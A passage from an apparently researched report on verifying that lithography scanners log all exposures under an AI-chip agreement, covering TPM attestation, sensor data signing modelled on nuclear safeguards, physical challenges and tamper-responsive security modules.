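So far, the verifier has a signed statement about the software but no signed exposure record. A host could answer the challenge while running approved software, restart with altered software and then write the record. To link the statement to the record, the module has to block use of the record-signing key whenever unapproved software has started.

*TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM*, a guide from the security software company wolfSSL, describes one method, called sealing, in which a TPM locks a secret to particular register values and releases it only when the registers match. But a released signing key would sit in the workstation's memory, where a fault in approved software might expose it. It would be safer to keep the key inside the TPM permanently and allow its use only when the registers match. The TPM can certify that it holds the key and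 enforces this condition, and the verifier could check that certification when the scanner enters service.

When the scanner finishes a batch of wafers, the logging program would put their exposure data into one file, along with a counter, the time and the previous record's hash, so that deleted or reordered records could be detected. The program would then hash the file and send the hash to the TPM, which would sign it only if its registers matched the required values. In the toy example, the key would work with a register value of 03 but not 28. A valid signature would therefore show that the workstation had started with approved software, without a separate challenge for every record.

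The TPM checks the registers, but not which program sent the request, so the operating system would have to reserve the key for the logging program. It could also add a value to a register before opening a maintenance session. The register would then no longer match, and nobody could use the key until the machine restarted.

With DICE, the key itself depends on the firmware, so altered firmware can't derive the approved firmware's key. The dose board could sign its pulse totals with its key. Alternatively, the workstation could check the boards at start-up and add their hashes to its own registers. That would need fewer signatures, but the boards' evidence would again depend on the workstation.

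### How many signatures would a scanner need?

A busy scanner creates a lot of data. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives a speed of up to 275 wafers an hour, with almost 100 copies of the pattern on each wafer. At 100 fields per wafer, the machine would make 275 × 100 = 27,500 exposures an hour. This is a harder test than the earlier estimates, which used about sixty full-size fields per wafer.

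Each signature can cover any amount of data, because the module signs a fixed-length hash of it. Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25, so at 275 wafers an hour, signing once per lot would take 11 signatures an hour.

| One signature covers | Signatures per hour | Time between signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 27,500 | 0.13 seconds |
| One wafer | 275 | 13 seconds |
| One lot of 25 wafers | 11 | 5.5 minutes |

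Even a very small processor could easily sign once per wafer, though it would be too slow to sign every field. In *LIRA-V*, Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan (2021) tested an attestation system on a 320-megahertz microcontroller with 16 kilobytes of working memory. Their timings imply that, excluding the time spent hashing memory, the process took about 1.3 seconds on one device and 2.6 on the other, including key exchange and signing.

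One signature for a whole lot would still protect every detail, since changing the dose of one field among 2,500 would change the hash. But the first entries would sit unsigned in ordinary memory for more than five minutes. Signing each wafer's record instead would cut the wait to about 13 seconds and add little work, so signing speed is not the obstacle.

### Updates and reference values

Keeping the list of approved software up to date would be harder. If each of ASML's quarterly patches changed the software on all of a scanner's roughly thirty computers, the verifier would need about 120 new reference values a year for each model. It would need them before the computers installed each patch, or machines that had not been tampered with would fail the check. Someone would also have to decide when to stop accepting old versions.

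An update could also lock the record-signing key. wolfSSL warns that a secret tied to the old register values will not open after the start-up software or kernel changes. The TPM standard lets the key's condition accept any register values that a named authority has signed, so the authority could approve an update without replacing the key. In a treaty, the host could not be that authority, because it could approve its own altered software.

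With DICE, any change to the measured firmware gives the board a new secret and a new key, so the verifier has to connect the new key to the same physical board. A permanent device key, as in SPDM, would make that connection. Designers can also reduce the number of changes by keeping the first piece of code small and rarely altering it. It would be better for the board to report calibration constants as separate signed measurements, because including them in the DICE calculation might produce a new key at every service visit.

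Even a perfect list of reference values could show only that the software was the approved version. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that most software will always contain bugs and that a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. It also considers a government that forces a cloud company to install a compromised program, in which case an unexplained hash would not protect customers. A scanner's verifier would face the same problem if a government pressured the manufacturer.

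The Trusted Computing Group suggests either one trusted audit that many customers can rely on or publishing the programs for anyone to inspect. A public log that nobody can secretly rewrite would make it hard to install a malicious version and then hide it. None of these measures guarantees that someone will find a well-hidden fault. Scanner manufacturers would probably resist publishing their control software, so an audit under confidentiality rules seems more realistic.

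False alarms would be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group worries that bad attestation results could get AI hardware worth millions condemned, and a single EUV scanner can cost hundreds of millions. A failed check might result from tampering, but it might equally come from a reference value that arrived late or a replacement board. The agreement would have to specify in advance whether production would stop, an inspector would visit or the verifier would only discount the affected records.

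Similar doubts apply to secure boot in AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include it in one of six largely independent layers for checking how states use large numbers of chips. They think the on-chip layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but expect that states could get round it until problems such as untrusted suppliers and tamper-proofing are substantially closer to being solved. They want highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot, and such designs would also be useful in a scanner.

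### Changes after start-up

A boot measurement describes programs at the moment they load. If the logging program has a bug in the code that reads network messages, an attacker could start the approved software, send it a malformed message and take control of the program in memory. The registers would still hold the approved values, and the TPM would keep signing. DICE has the same weakness, because the program already has its secret by then.

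Run-time attestation is meant to close this gap by measuring memory while the device is operating. The verifier sends a challenge, and a protected routine calculates a result from the challenge and the current contents of memory. The routine has to run without interruption, because otherwise malicious code could move to memory the routine has already checked.

*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes VRASED, the first such system with a mathematical proof of its security. A small circuit monitors the processor and allows only the attestation routine to use the secret key. The researchers wrote the required properties as logical formulas and used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to prove that the circuit satisfied them. They then proved that the properties together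 gave the security they wanted. The work also exposed a flaw in an earlier design, SMART, which relied on interrupts stopping as soon as software disabled them. They actually stop after a brief delay, during which an attacker could have obtained the key.

VRASED's proof applies to simple microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, though proof tools have improved since 2018, so the size limit may matter less now. The proof assumes that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the source code into machine instructions without changing its meaning. It excludes physical attacks, which a scanner's host could attempt. VRASED also uses a secret key that the verifier shares. This would be awkward for a treaty, because a verifier with the key could fabricate evidence against the host. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking one does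 not require the private key.

Shepherd and colleagues used signatures in LIRA-V, in which two devices check each other's memory before opening an encrypted connection. In a scanner, a dose board could use this method to check the workstation before sending it data. The whole exchange took about 11 seconds when each device measured 64 kilobytes and 31 seconds for 256 kilobytes. LIRA-V also excludes sophisticated physical attacks and assumes that nothing interrupts the measurement.

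That assumption would be a problem for a scanner's motion control. Measuring 256 kilobytes took each device around 15 seconds, while ASML's boards, as Voskes described them, repeat their calculations 20,000 times a second. A board that stopped for 15 seconds would miss 300,000 cycles. A faster processor or a dedicated hashing circuit would greatly shorten the pause, and the scanner could take measurements between lots. But the host controls the production schedule and could use it to predict measurements. Its malicious code could remove itself beforehand and return afterwards.

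A hash of the program's memory can also miss attacks that don't change the code. An attacker might change a calibration constant stored elsewhere, or make approved instructions run in the wrong order. Some researchers therefore record the path a program takes through its code and compare it with the permitted paths. This can detect instructions running in the wrong order, but a false constant might not change the path.

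Another approach is to make the important program smaller and isolate it. Confidential computing uses processor features to run a program in an encrypted compartment that the main operating system cannot read or alter. The Trusted Computing Group says this shrinks the trusted computing base, although a malicious operator may still learn about or influence the program through indirect effects such as timing, known as side channels. If the workstation had a suitable processor, the logging program could run in such a compartment, apart from the millions of lines of control software, but it would still depend on that software for the exposure data.

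## Can a signed record still be false?

Attestation can show that a scanner ran the approved programs, but the log those programs produce is accurate only if they received accurate signals. A host could feed the programs signals for exposures that never happened, or make real exposures while the signing electronics were disconnected or replaced, which would leave no record of those exposures.

### Records of exposures that never happened

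Invented exposures are possible in principle, because ASML tests its real control software on simulators that are good enough to reveal real faults. Nagy and Cleophas describe a case in which the simulator revealed a bug in new ASML software for centring a slightly displaced wafer. The bug would otherwise have turned up only on a prototype machine.

By 2022 the simulation extended beyond the scanner. Sytsma describes a "virtual fab" that sends jobs to the control software through the same standard interface that a chipmaker's production system uses. Engineers could supply real machine and wafer data, or synthetic data with any traits and disturbances they chose. Sytsma calls the result a "Turing test" of lithography, after the test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The errors listed for overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lands on another, are at most 0.14 nanometres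 and are presumably the differences between simulated and real results.

ASML built these simulation tools to find bugs, and they may not reproduce everything a verifier could ask for, such as the energy of every laser pulse. But neither secure boot nor measured boot would detect the simulation, because it runs the approved software.

Even a genuine sensor can give a false reading if someone interferes with what it senses. *PhyFuzz*, a system that tests sensors with sound, laser light and electromagnetic signals, found 46 vulnerabilities in 13 sensors of nine types. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a scanner's sensors.

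### Exposures that leave no record

The role of the signing electronics determines how hard it is to expose wafers without them. If they only monitor signals on a cable, the host can unplug them and the scanner will still work.

The workstation is harder to do without, but much of its work is not urgent. Zhang and Huang give about three seconds for changing the illumination mode and several seconds for general mechanical settings. A second computer with a copy of the control software could probably take over without matching microsecond timing.

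The dose and synchronisation boards would be much harder to replace. During an exposure, the control system coordinates the laser, the stages and the slit, adjusts the strength of the light and keeps the wafer's surface in focus. Its fastest control loops typically repeat every 20 microseconds. A host that took a board out of this process would need a substitute that did the same job at the same speed, with the right interfaces, algorithms and calibration constants. Zhang and Huang put the control system at almost a third of a lithography machine's cost and a third of its volume, so replacing all of it would be a huge project, but the host would need to replace only the boards that report to the verifier.

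Most chipmakers probably couldn't do this alone, but a state with its own lithography industry could attempt it. China has such an industry. Zhang and Huang list the Chinese company SMEE among the few makers of these machines, and Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for older ASML equipment. The engineering would be difficult, but much easier than building a scanner, and a substitute board that worked once should work on other scanners of the same model. Using a genuine spare board without the verifier's module would be easier still, so an agreement would have to track spare parts as well as machines.

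### Signing beside the sensor

One remedy for false inputs is to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible, which leaves fewer places where the host can change them. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) gives three principles for arms-control sensors: sign all data at the source, number every message, and put the electronics in an enclosure that destroys the key when it detects tampering.

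Nuclear inspectors have tried signing data from equipment that belongs to the plant they are inspecting. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a small box for this, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). It sits on the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer and sends the inspectors a signed copy of the data. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, report on nine months of use at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in Britain. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and another from a weighing scale, at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. The boxes recorded 698 barcode readings and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's data. They did not interfere with the plant.

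Signing was inexpensive and quick. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists about $370 of parts for a later prototype and gives a signing time of around 5 milliseconds. A scanner working at full speed exposes a field every 0.13 seconds, so signing once per field would keep the signing chip busy for about 4 per cent of the time. The laser pulses come too quickly to sign one by one, but the chip could sign all of a field's readings together. The scanner would not have to wait, because the chip would sign a copy of the readings.

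The position of the signing box matters because data can be altered before reaching it. In *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain that the box at Springfields received its weights from a terminal connected to the scale, at a point the inspectors and the operator had agreed on. If someone had tampered with the terminal, the box would have signed the wrong weight. A scanner's host would probably negotiate over where to connect the box, since the raw signals may reveal more of its trade secrets than a summary would.

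A box that only listens can also record data incorrectly by accident. Its clock drifts slightly relative to the sender's, so in theory it might misread a bit and turn a P in a barcode into a Q. It cannot request a retransmission, because the operator does not allow it to interfere. Thomas and colleagues could not produce this error in months of testing, but an agreement would need a way to settle such a discrepancy without treating it as fraud.

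Designers can move the protection inside the chip that reads the sensor. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes VERSA, a small hardware monitor that guards the memory addresses where sensor readings first appear in digital form. Software can read them only with a single-use authorisation, even if malicious code controls everything else on the chip. The researchers designed VERSA to stop private data leaking from household devices, but a similar monitor could keep altered software away from a dose reading. VERSA resets the whole chip if anything interrupts an authorised reading, and a dose board would need a different response because a reset mid-exposure could ruin the wafer. VERSA also cannot verify that the voltage at the chip's input came from the real sensor.

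### Making the module hard to remove

Signing at the sensor doesn't protect the messages that boards send one another. Authenticated links would protect them, because each message carries a short code that the sender computes with a secret key. The other boards would also reject a substitute board that lacked the key.

The difficulty is that a 5-millisecond signature would last for 250 cycles of a 20-microsecond control loop. Codes based on a shared key, such as HMAC, need far less computing, but even a dedicated circuit might take a microsecond or two at each end. Even small delays matter to ASML. Roos explains that its tracing project aimed to keep computing tasks out of the sequence that sets the scanner's pace. A designer could avoid the delay by letting the boards exchange messages at full speed while each keeps a running hash, then comparing the signed hashes after every field. This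 would reveal a changed message but not block it.

Authenticated links would also create new ways for a scanner to fail. After a repair, someone would have to install keys on the new board and certify it. If a check failed during an exposure, the machine could stop and perhaps lose the wafer. It could also carry on and log the failure, but then tampering by the host could look like a faulty cable.

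The verifier also needs to know when the module is missing. The EDAS boxes at Springfields could not detect when the operator's cable was disconnected, or when data were passing along wires in it that were supposed to be unused. Hymel and Thomas list both problems among the lessons of the trial, and the later version reports both. But with such a report, inspectors still would not know what happened while the cable was disconnected.

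A stronger approach is to make exposure impossible without the module. Operators usually want the reverse. Thomas and colleagues' requirements for EDAS include that a failed box must not affect the operator's signal, and that the operator can physically bypass the box at any time and for any reason. Chipmakers would have good reason to ask for the same, but no verifier could rely on a module that can be bypassed to keep a complete record.

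The module could approve each batch, which would add almost no delay, but the host would only have to defeat the approval check to bypass it. Alternatively, the module could do work that the exposure needs, such as calculating the dose from the pulse energies. This would be much harder to bypass because the host would have to reproduce that work at full speed. However, the module would have to meet the timing of the dose board and be as reliable as the rest of the scanner. At 275 wafers an hour, the fab would lose 6,600 exposure passes if the module failed for a day.

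A compromise would be to let the scanner run for a limited time after a failure. Suppose the limit is one hour and the host fakes a failure every month. At 275 passes an hour, the host would gain 3,300 unrecorded passes a year. At roughly 100 passes per finished wafer, that is 33 wafers, or around 400 working AI dies at the low yield assumed earlier for a thousand hidden wafers. A verifier might accept that much unrecorded production from one scanner, but would have to add it up across a large fleet and limit how often the allowance could be used.

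### The IAEA's sealed camera

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, avoids the problem of an exposed cable by sealing the sensor and the signing electronics in one unit. Its cameras watch storage areas, fuel ponds and transit points in plants that belong to the inspected states. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that the agency had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. The newest system at that time kept the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys in a secure core that actively detected tampering. An inspected state would have to break into the core to replace the sensor's signal with a false one.

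Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes how the camera signs each image, encrypts it and stores it on an internal memory card. Equipment in a sealed cabinet collects further copies. The inspectorate issues the certificates for the cameras' keys, so a host cannot introduce a camera of its own. Tampering with the housing destroys the keys. The camera and the cabinet both have backup power, and the camera regularly reports on its own condition. These precautions against ordinary faults also make cheating harder, because a host can't easily blame a missing hour of images on a power cut or a broken network cable.

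The core does not protect the view in front of the lens. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues (2014), pointed out that a camera would sign an image of a photograph placed in front of it. The paper suggested positioning several cameras so that each has another in view. The IAEA also compares its pictures with readings from radiation detectors. According to Fournier, inspectors can use the images to identify what caused a change in radiation, so a host would have to deceive two kinds of instrument consistently.

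A scanner could have a similar sealed unit containing the pulse-energy sensor, the circuit that digitises its signal and a signing chip. That would protect the reading from tampering in the cables and software between the sensor and the signature. The unit would still sign a reading of laser light that never reached a wafer, so the verifier would want signed data from the wafer stage too. Maintenance would be harder, because replacing a worn sensor would mean replacing the whole unit and registering a new key.

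### The test-ban stations

The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has to collect evidence from stations in states that might want to hide a nuclear test. The treaty lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and others that detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* urged the network's designers to sign the data and protect the sensors against tampering.

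Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe the system that resulted. Seismic stations divide their data into frames, which last less than ten seconds for the faster type of measurement. In the newer of two data formats, the station signs each sensor's data separately, then signs the whole frame, which also has a sequence number. The private key stays in a tamper-resistant device that reports attempted tampering. Stations also report whether the clock is correct, whether a calibration signal is on, and whether the equipment vault is open. Primary stations must deliver at least 98 per cent of their expected data, and 97 per cent must arrive within five minutes of recording. A host therefore has little time to edit a signal and can leave out little data to conceal one.

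Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a "two-factor" approach, in which analysts supplement signatures by looking for sudden changes in a station's background signal and comparing its data with the rest of the network. A large earthquake reaches stations in many countries at times that seismologists can calculate, so if a state replaced its live signal with a quiet recording, the next big earthquake would expose the substitution.

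A fab has no equivalent of an earthquake, but other machines do handle the same wafers. One develops the coating and another measures the pattern. The scanner also detects the earlier layers when it aligns the next one. If a verifier compared all these records, a cheating host would have to invent a much larger set of consistent data. But the host owns all of these machines, whereas most seismic stations are in other countries. The comparison would be more convincing if the verifier owned one of the instruments, such as a meter on the laser's power supply.

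### Physical challenges

The test-ban stations also accept signed commands, such as an order from the data centre to calibrate. The station checks the command, carries it out and replies. Calibration keeps the instruments accurate, but the same idea can be used to test whether a sensor is measuring the real world. The verifier makes an unpredictable physical change and checks that it shows up in the data.

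Baldwin and colleagues did this with light. Their camera viewed a scene through about two metres of mirrors and lenses, a path that someone might intercept. They shone an LED in one of four colours along a parallel path onto the scene and looked for the spot in the camera's image. A photograph or an old recording would not show the right colour at the right moment. The spot was visible in the experiment, but the researchers had not yet automated the check or tested it against an attacker.

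*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* reports a fuller test, on a detector of the kind that might measure nuclear warheads. Fuzz testing means giving a system random inputs and watching how it behaves. To get a baseline, the researchers measured a weak radioactive caesium source 100 times for 30 seconds each, with a different random combination of detector settings every time. They then installed malicious software, repeated the measurements with the same sequence of settings, and compared each one with the baseline measurement taken at the same settings.

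Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same result twice. The researchers therefore needed a score that allowed for chance. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels, and the score is:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (x − y)² / (x + y)

Here x and y are a channel's counts in the two measurements, and the sum runs over all the channels. A score near 1 means chance could explain the differences. A channel with 1,000 counts in one measurement and 1,100 in the other adds 100² / 2,100, or about 4.8, to the sum. With 100 and 110 counts it adds about 0.5, so the same 10 per cent change is much easier to detect with more data.

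The researchers tried two kinds of tampering:

- In the time-based attack, the software duplicated 10 per cent of the detections between 2 and 3 pm, when the host expected the inspection. That would let the host remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material without changing the count. The random settings included the computer's clock, which the test set to times between 1 and 4 pm. With an alarm threshold of 2, the honest system raised no alarms and the tampered one exceeded the threshold in 38 of 100 measurements.
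- In the counts-based attack, the software added or dropped detections to bring the total close to an expected value of 9,580. The detector drifted more in this test, so the researchers set the threshold at 4. The tampered system exceeded it 70 times out of 100. The honest system exceeded it once, in the first measurement, probably because of an effect at start-up.

Both attacks changed a standard software library while the program was running, so a hash of the measurement program's source code would have looked correct. The test detected them because it examined the behaviour of the whole system, including the hardware.

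Random testing could still miss a narrower attack. If malicious code acts on a fraction p of the possible settings, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the one-hour window, p was a third and 100 tests were almost certain to find the code. If p were one in a thousand, 100 tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also warn that an attack might activate only when the detector identified uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never trigger it. The equivalent in a scanner would be code that acted only when a particular mask was loaded.

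The method also needs a trusted baseline, which is a problem for a machine that has already spent years with its host. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) tried using a second detector as the reference, a "golden copy" that would stay with the inspectors. The tests covered three detectors from two manufacturers. Ordinary differences between detectors produced scores of about 3 to 15, so a simple threshold no longer worked. The tampering was still obvious in a plot of the scores against one of the settings. However, the attack duplicated half of the detections, five times the proportion in the earlier experiment, and a subtler attack might have been indistinguishable from the normal differences.

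A challenge to the scanner should produce something physical, because a good simulator could calculate a plausible digital reply. The verifier could choose random doses and focus settings at short notice, have the scanner print them on a test wafer, and measure the wafer on equipment it trusted. A wafer has room for almost 100 fields, so one wafer could test about 90 settings. If every field also needed a new illumination mode, at about three seconds per change, the test would take a little under five minutes. The verifier would have to make sure the host had not printed the wafer on another scanner. Small differences between machines, which were a nuisance for Li and colleagues, might help identify the scanner that printed it.

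A successful challenge would show that a working scanner was connected at that moment, but the host could attach a simulator an hour later. The challenges would therefore have to arrive without warning during normal production. One challenge a day would take about 0.3 per cent of the scanner's time, and someone would also have to collect and measure the wafers.

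## How does a secure module protect its keys?

Signed exposure records are useful only while the host can't get the signing key, so the secure module that holds it has to withstand drills and probes as well as software attacks. Designers can protect it in three ways:

- Tamper resistance makes the module hard to enter, for example by covering its chips with hard epoxy.
- Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves marks for an inspector to find, such as a cracked seal.
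- Tamper response means that the module detects an attack and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. This automatic erasure is called zeroization.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that tamper evidence is enough for AI chips if inspectors can examine the devices and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. A scanner is a borderline case. If an inspector examines the module every six months and the host extracts the key the day after a visit, the host could sign false records until the next visit. The inspector would then reject those records, but the host would already have the chips. Tamper response should erase the key before the host can copy it.

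### Inside a high-grade module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed computer that stores keys and uses them to sign or encrypt data. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes one designed for the highest certification levels. If the module detects tampering, it destroys its secrets and permanently stops working. Manufacturers publish few details of these defences, but Petrie and Aarne describe the usual methods.

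The outer layer is often a mesh, a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading and triggers the response.

Other sensors can detect attacks that leave the walls intact. An attacker might briefly change the supply voltage to make the processor skip an instruction, or cool the memory so it holds its contents longer without power. High-grade modules can therefore monitor voltage, temperature, light and radiation. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out the sensors and letting each one trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

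The key sits in memory that needs constant power, and a battery supplies both the memory and the sensors when the mains is off. Disconnecting the battery doesn't help an attacker. IBM warns in its manual for an older model, the 4769, that removing battery power erases the protected memory and leaves the module permanently inoperable.

A module can also leak its key while working normally, because a chip's power use depends slightly on the bits it processes. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, points to masking as a defence. In a simple version, the chip picks a random bit r for each key bit k and stores r and k ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever k is, so measuring only one reveals nothing about k, and an attacker has to combine noisy measurements of both.

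Bellemare's defence against induced faults is redundancy, doing the same calculation more than once and comparing the results. The IBM 4770 runs two pairs of processors in step and compares them on every cycle. IBM lists this as a reliability feature, but it should also catch many deliberate faults.

### What the certificates test

The main North American standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US standards institute NIST published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It sets four levels of security in eleven areas, including physical protection, software and the handling of keys. Accredited laboratories test whether a module meets the requirements. Utimaco (2021), an HSM manufacturer, summarised the physical requirements of the previous version, FIPS 140-2:

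| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence |
| 3 | Detection and response for covers and doors |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole module, plus protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature |

According to NIST, the only major change in FIPS 140-3 was to add requirements for resisting non-invasive attacks, such as measuring a module's power use. A scanner's module would need Level 4, because the host could drill through the wall of a Level 3 module instead of opening its cover.

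Even Level 4 has limits. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the attackers it has in mind, and warns that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure module. NIST's *Certificate #4079* gives the IBM 4769 an overall rating of Level 4 but lists "mitigation of other attacks" as "N/A". Under FIPS 140-2, that category included power analysis and induced faults.

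Certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and certificates under its successor, FIPS 140-3, are slow to arrive. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review for FIPS 140-3 and another 234 in laboratory testing. A verifier might have few certified modules to choose from.

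The Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, takes a different approach. Evaluators look for the easiest successful attack and score the effort it takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives separate points for developing an attack and for repeating it on another device. Here is an invented attack on a secure chip:

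| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Design information | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specially made: 5 | Specially made: 6 |
| Total | 15 | 12 |

The total of 27 falls in the "moderate" band, from 25 to 30. A chip earns the top rating, "high", only if every attack on it scores at least 31. If every chip shared one master key, the first successful attack would expose them all. Repeating the attack would then add no points, and the total would drop to 15, too low for any rating. Each scanner therefore needs its own key.

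Sealed boxes have their own scale, on which "high" starts at 35 points. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adds points if an attacker needs long access to the device and might be caught. Needing access for a week or more adds nine points, but unlimited access adds none. An attack that scored 35 against a payment terminal in a shop might therefore score only 26 if the attacker is a host with the box in its own building. A verifier should check which situation the evaluators assumed.

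ENISA says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip, although they can estimate how long a slower attack would take. A scanner's host could spend years and could practise on modules of the same type.

### Three forms for a scanner

The smallest option is a secure chip, like the one in a bank card, soldered to a control board. It can usually keep its key without a battery. But the rest of the board is exposed, so a host could change the signals that reach the chip without tampering with the chip itself.

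The second option is a sealed HSM. The IBM 4770 is a card that plugs into a computer, so a similar module could fit in the scanner's workstation. The module's own processors could assemble and check the exposure record behind the mesh, but the data would still arrive from unprotected boards.

Enclosing a whole control board would close some of that gap. If one mesh surrounded both the dose board and the signing chip, the host could not reach the wires between them. The sensor's cable would still enter from outside unless the sensor were enclosed too.

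Larger enclosures are harder to cool and maintain, and their greater surface area leaves more room for flaws. For cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air pass through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe, or using a closed liquid loop that releases its heat at the wall. They would prefer an enclosure that nobody could open once sealed, but then a single failed part could disable the whole unit. If each board had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 30 boards would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure in that year (1 − 0.98³⁰).

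If the workstation and the dose board each signed their own records, the best compromise might be to put an HSM in the workstation and a small enclosure around the dose board.

### Enclosures that supply the key

An enclosure can also supply the key itself. No two meshes come out of the factory exactly alike, and a circuit can turn their small electrical differences into a number. A mesh used this way is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The module measures its mesh and recalculates the key at each start-up, so it doesn't need to store the key while the power is off. If someone has drilled through the mesh in the meantime, the measurements should be different and the module can't recover the key.

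Heat and voltage also affect the measurements, so the module has to correct small errors. One simple method copies each key bit five times and combines the copies with five bits from the mesh. Suppose the key bit is 1 and the mesh gives 10110:

11111 ⊕ 10110 = 01001

The module stores 01001. Later, heat changes one of the mesh bits, giving 10100:

10100 ⊕ 01001 = 11101

Most of the bits are 1, so the module recovers the correct key bit. If drilling changed three of the five mesh bits, it would recover the wrong key bit. Real designs use more efficient codes but have the same trade-off. A module that tolerates more wear and temperature change may also still recover its key after someone drills a small hole.

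Petrie and Aarne note that a PUF needs no battery, which would suit a machine that might spend months in storage. But calculating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits when the module uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a PUF with active sensors and arranging the wires so that nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF.

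### Daily life in a fab

Most commercial HSMs are in computer rooms, and nobody appears to have published tests of one inside a scanner. Vibration from a scanner's fast-moving stages could cause a hairline crack in a module's mesh, which could be mistaken for drilling. A module in the electronics racks would probably be exposed to less vibration than one near the stages, but it would need long vibration tests before anyone relied on it.

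Heat is also a problem. Thales, another HSM manufacturer, lists a warning at 75°C in its *HSM Alarm Codes*, and a failed fan could push a module past a limit like this without any attack. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, one of the company's USB modules shuts down while temperature or voltage is outside the normal range. For a scanner, that would be a better response to mild overheating than erasing the key.

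The battery should carry a module through a power cut, but it eventually runs down. Thales' *Hardware Reference* gives the battery in one card an expected lifetime of ten years, so a scanner in use for 20 years would need at least one replacement battery. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM 7 Battery* describes another card, which warns its owner when the regulated voltage drops below 2.75 volts. Below 2.5 volts, the card treats the flat battery as tampering and stops working until someone replaces the battery.

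IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries* tells the engineer to remove the card from the computer and have a USB power supply ready before changing two coin cells. On a scanner, the verifier would want an inspector to replace the batteries or watch, because an engineer handling the module could also attack it.

Other repairs can cause alarms. According to Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior*, opening the fan compartment of one of the company's HSMs counts as tampering, so Thales discourages owners from replacing the fans. Owners can clean the air filter without opening the compartment. A scanner's module would need a similar layout, with the parts that engineers replace most often outside the protected boundary.

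### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose an agreement covers 300 scanners with three modules each, and each module has one false alarm every 20 years. The verifier would see 300 × 3 / 20 = 45 false alarms a year, almost one a week. If the host also made one real attack a year, about 98 per cent of the alarms would be false.

A false alarm would not invalidate earlier records, because the verifier can still check old signatures with the public key after the module erases the private key. But from the next wafer on, an honest host would have to either stop production or continue without valid records.

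Commercial users can often restore their keys after a tamper alarm. Thales' *Tamper Events* tells owners to clear the alarm, set up the module again and reload its contents from a backup. A backup would be unsafe for a scanner, because anyone who had it could forge records. The scanner would instead need a new key, which the verifier would have to certify.

An agreement could limit the damage by requiring two modules, both of which would normally sign each record. If one failed, the verifier would accept the other's signature alone for a week while someone fitted a replacement. With one false alarm per module every 20 years, both would fail within a week of each other about once in 10,000 years on one scanner, or once in 35 years across 300 scanners. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a power surge could destroy both keys at once, so the modules should have separate power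 supplies, and each site should keep certified spares under seal.

The modules could also regularly send the verifier signed sensor readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest a frequent "all OK" signal from AI chips, with an investigation if it stops. On a scanner, a voltage that had fallen slowly for months would suggest an old battery, while a sudden break in the mesh would be more suspicious. The host would have to hand over the failed module for examination, and could not restart it or throw it away.

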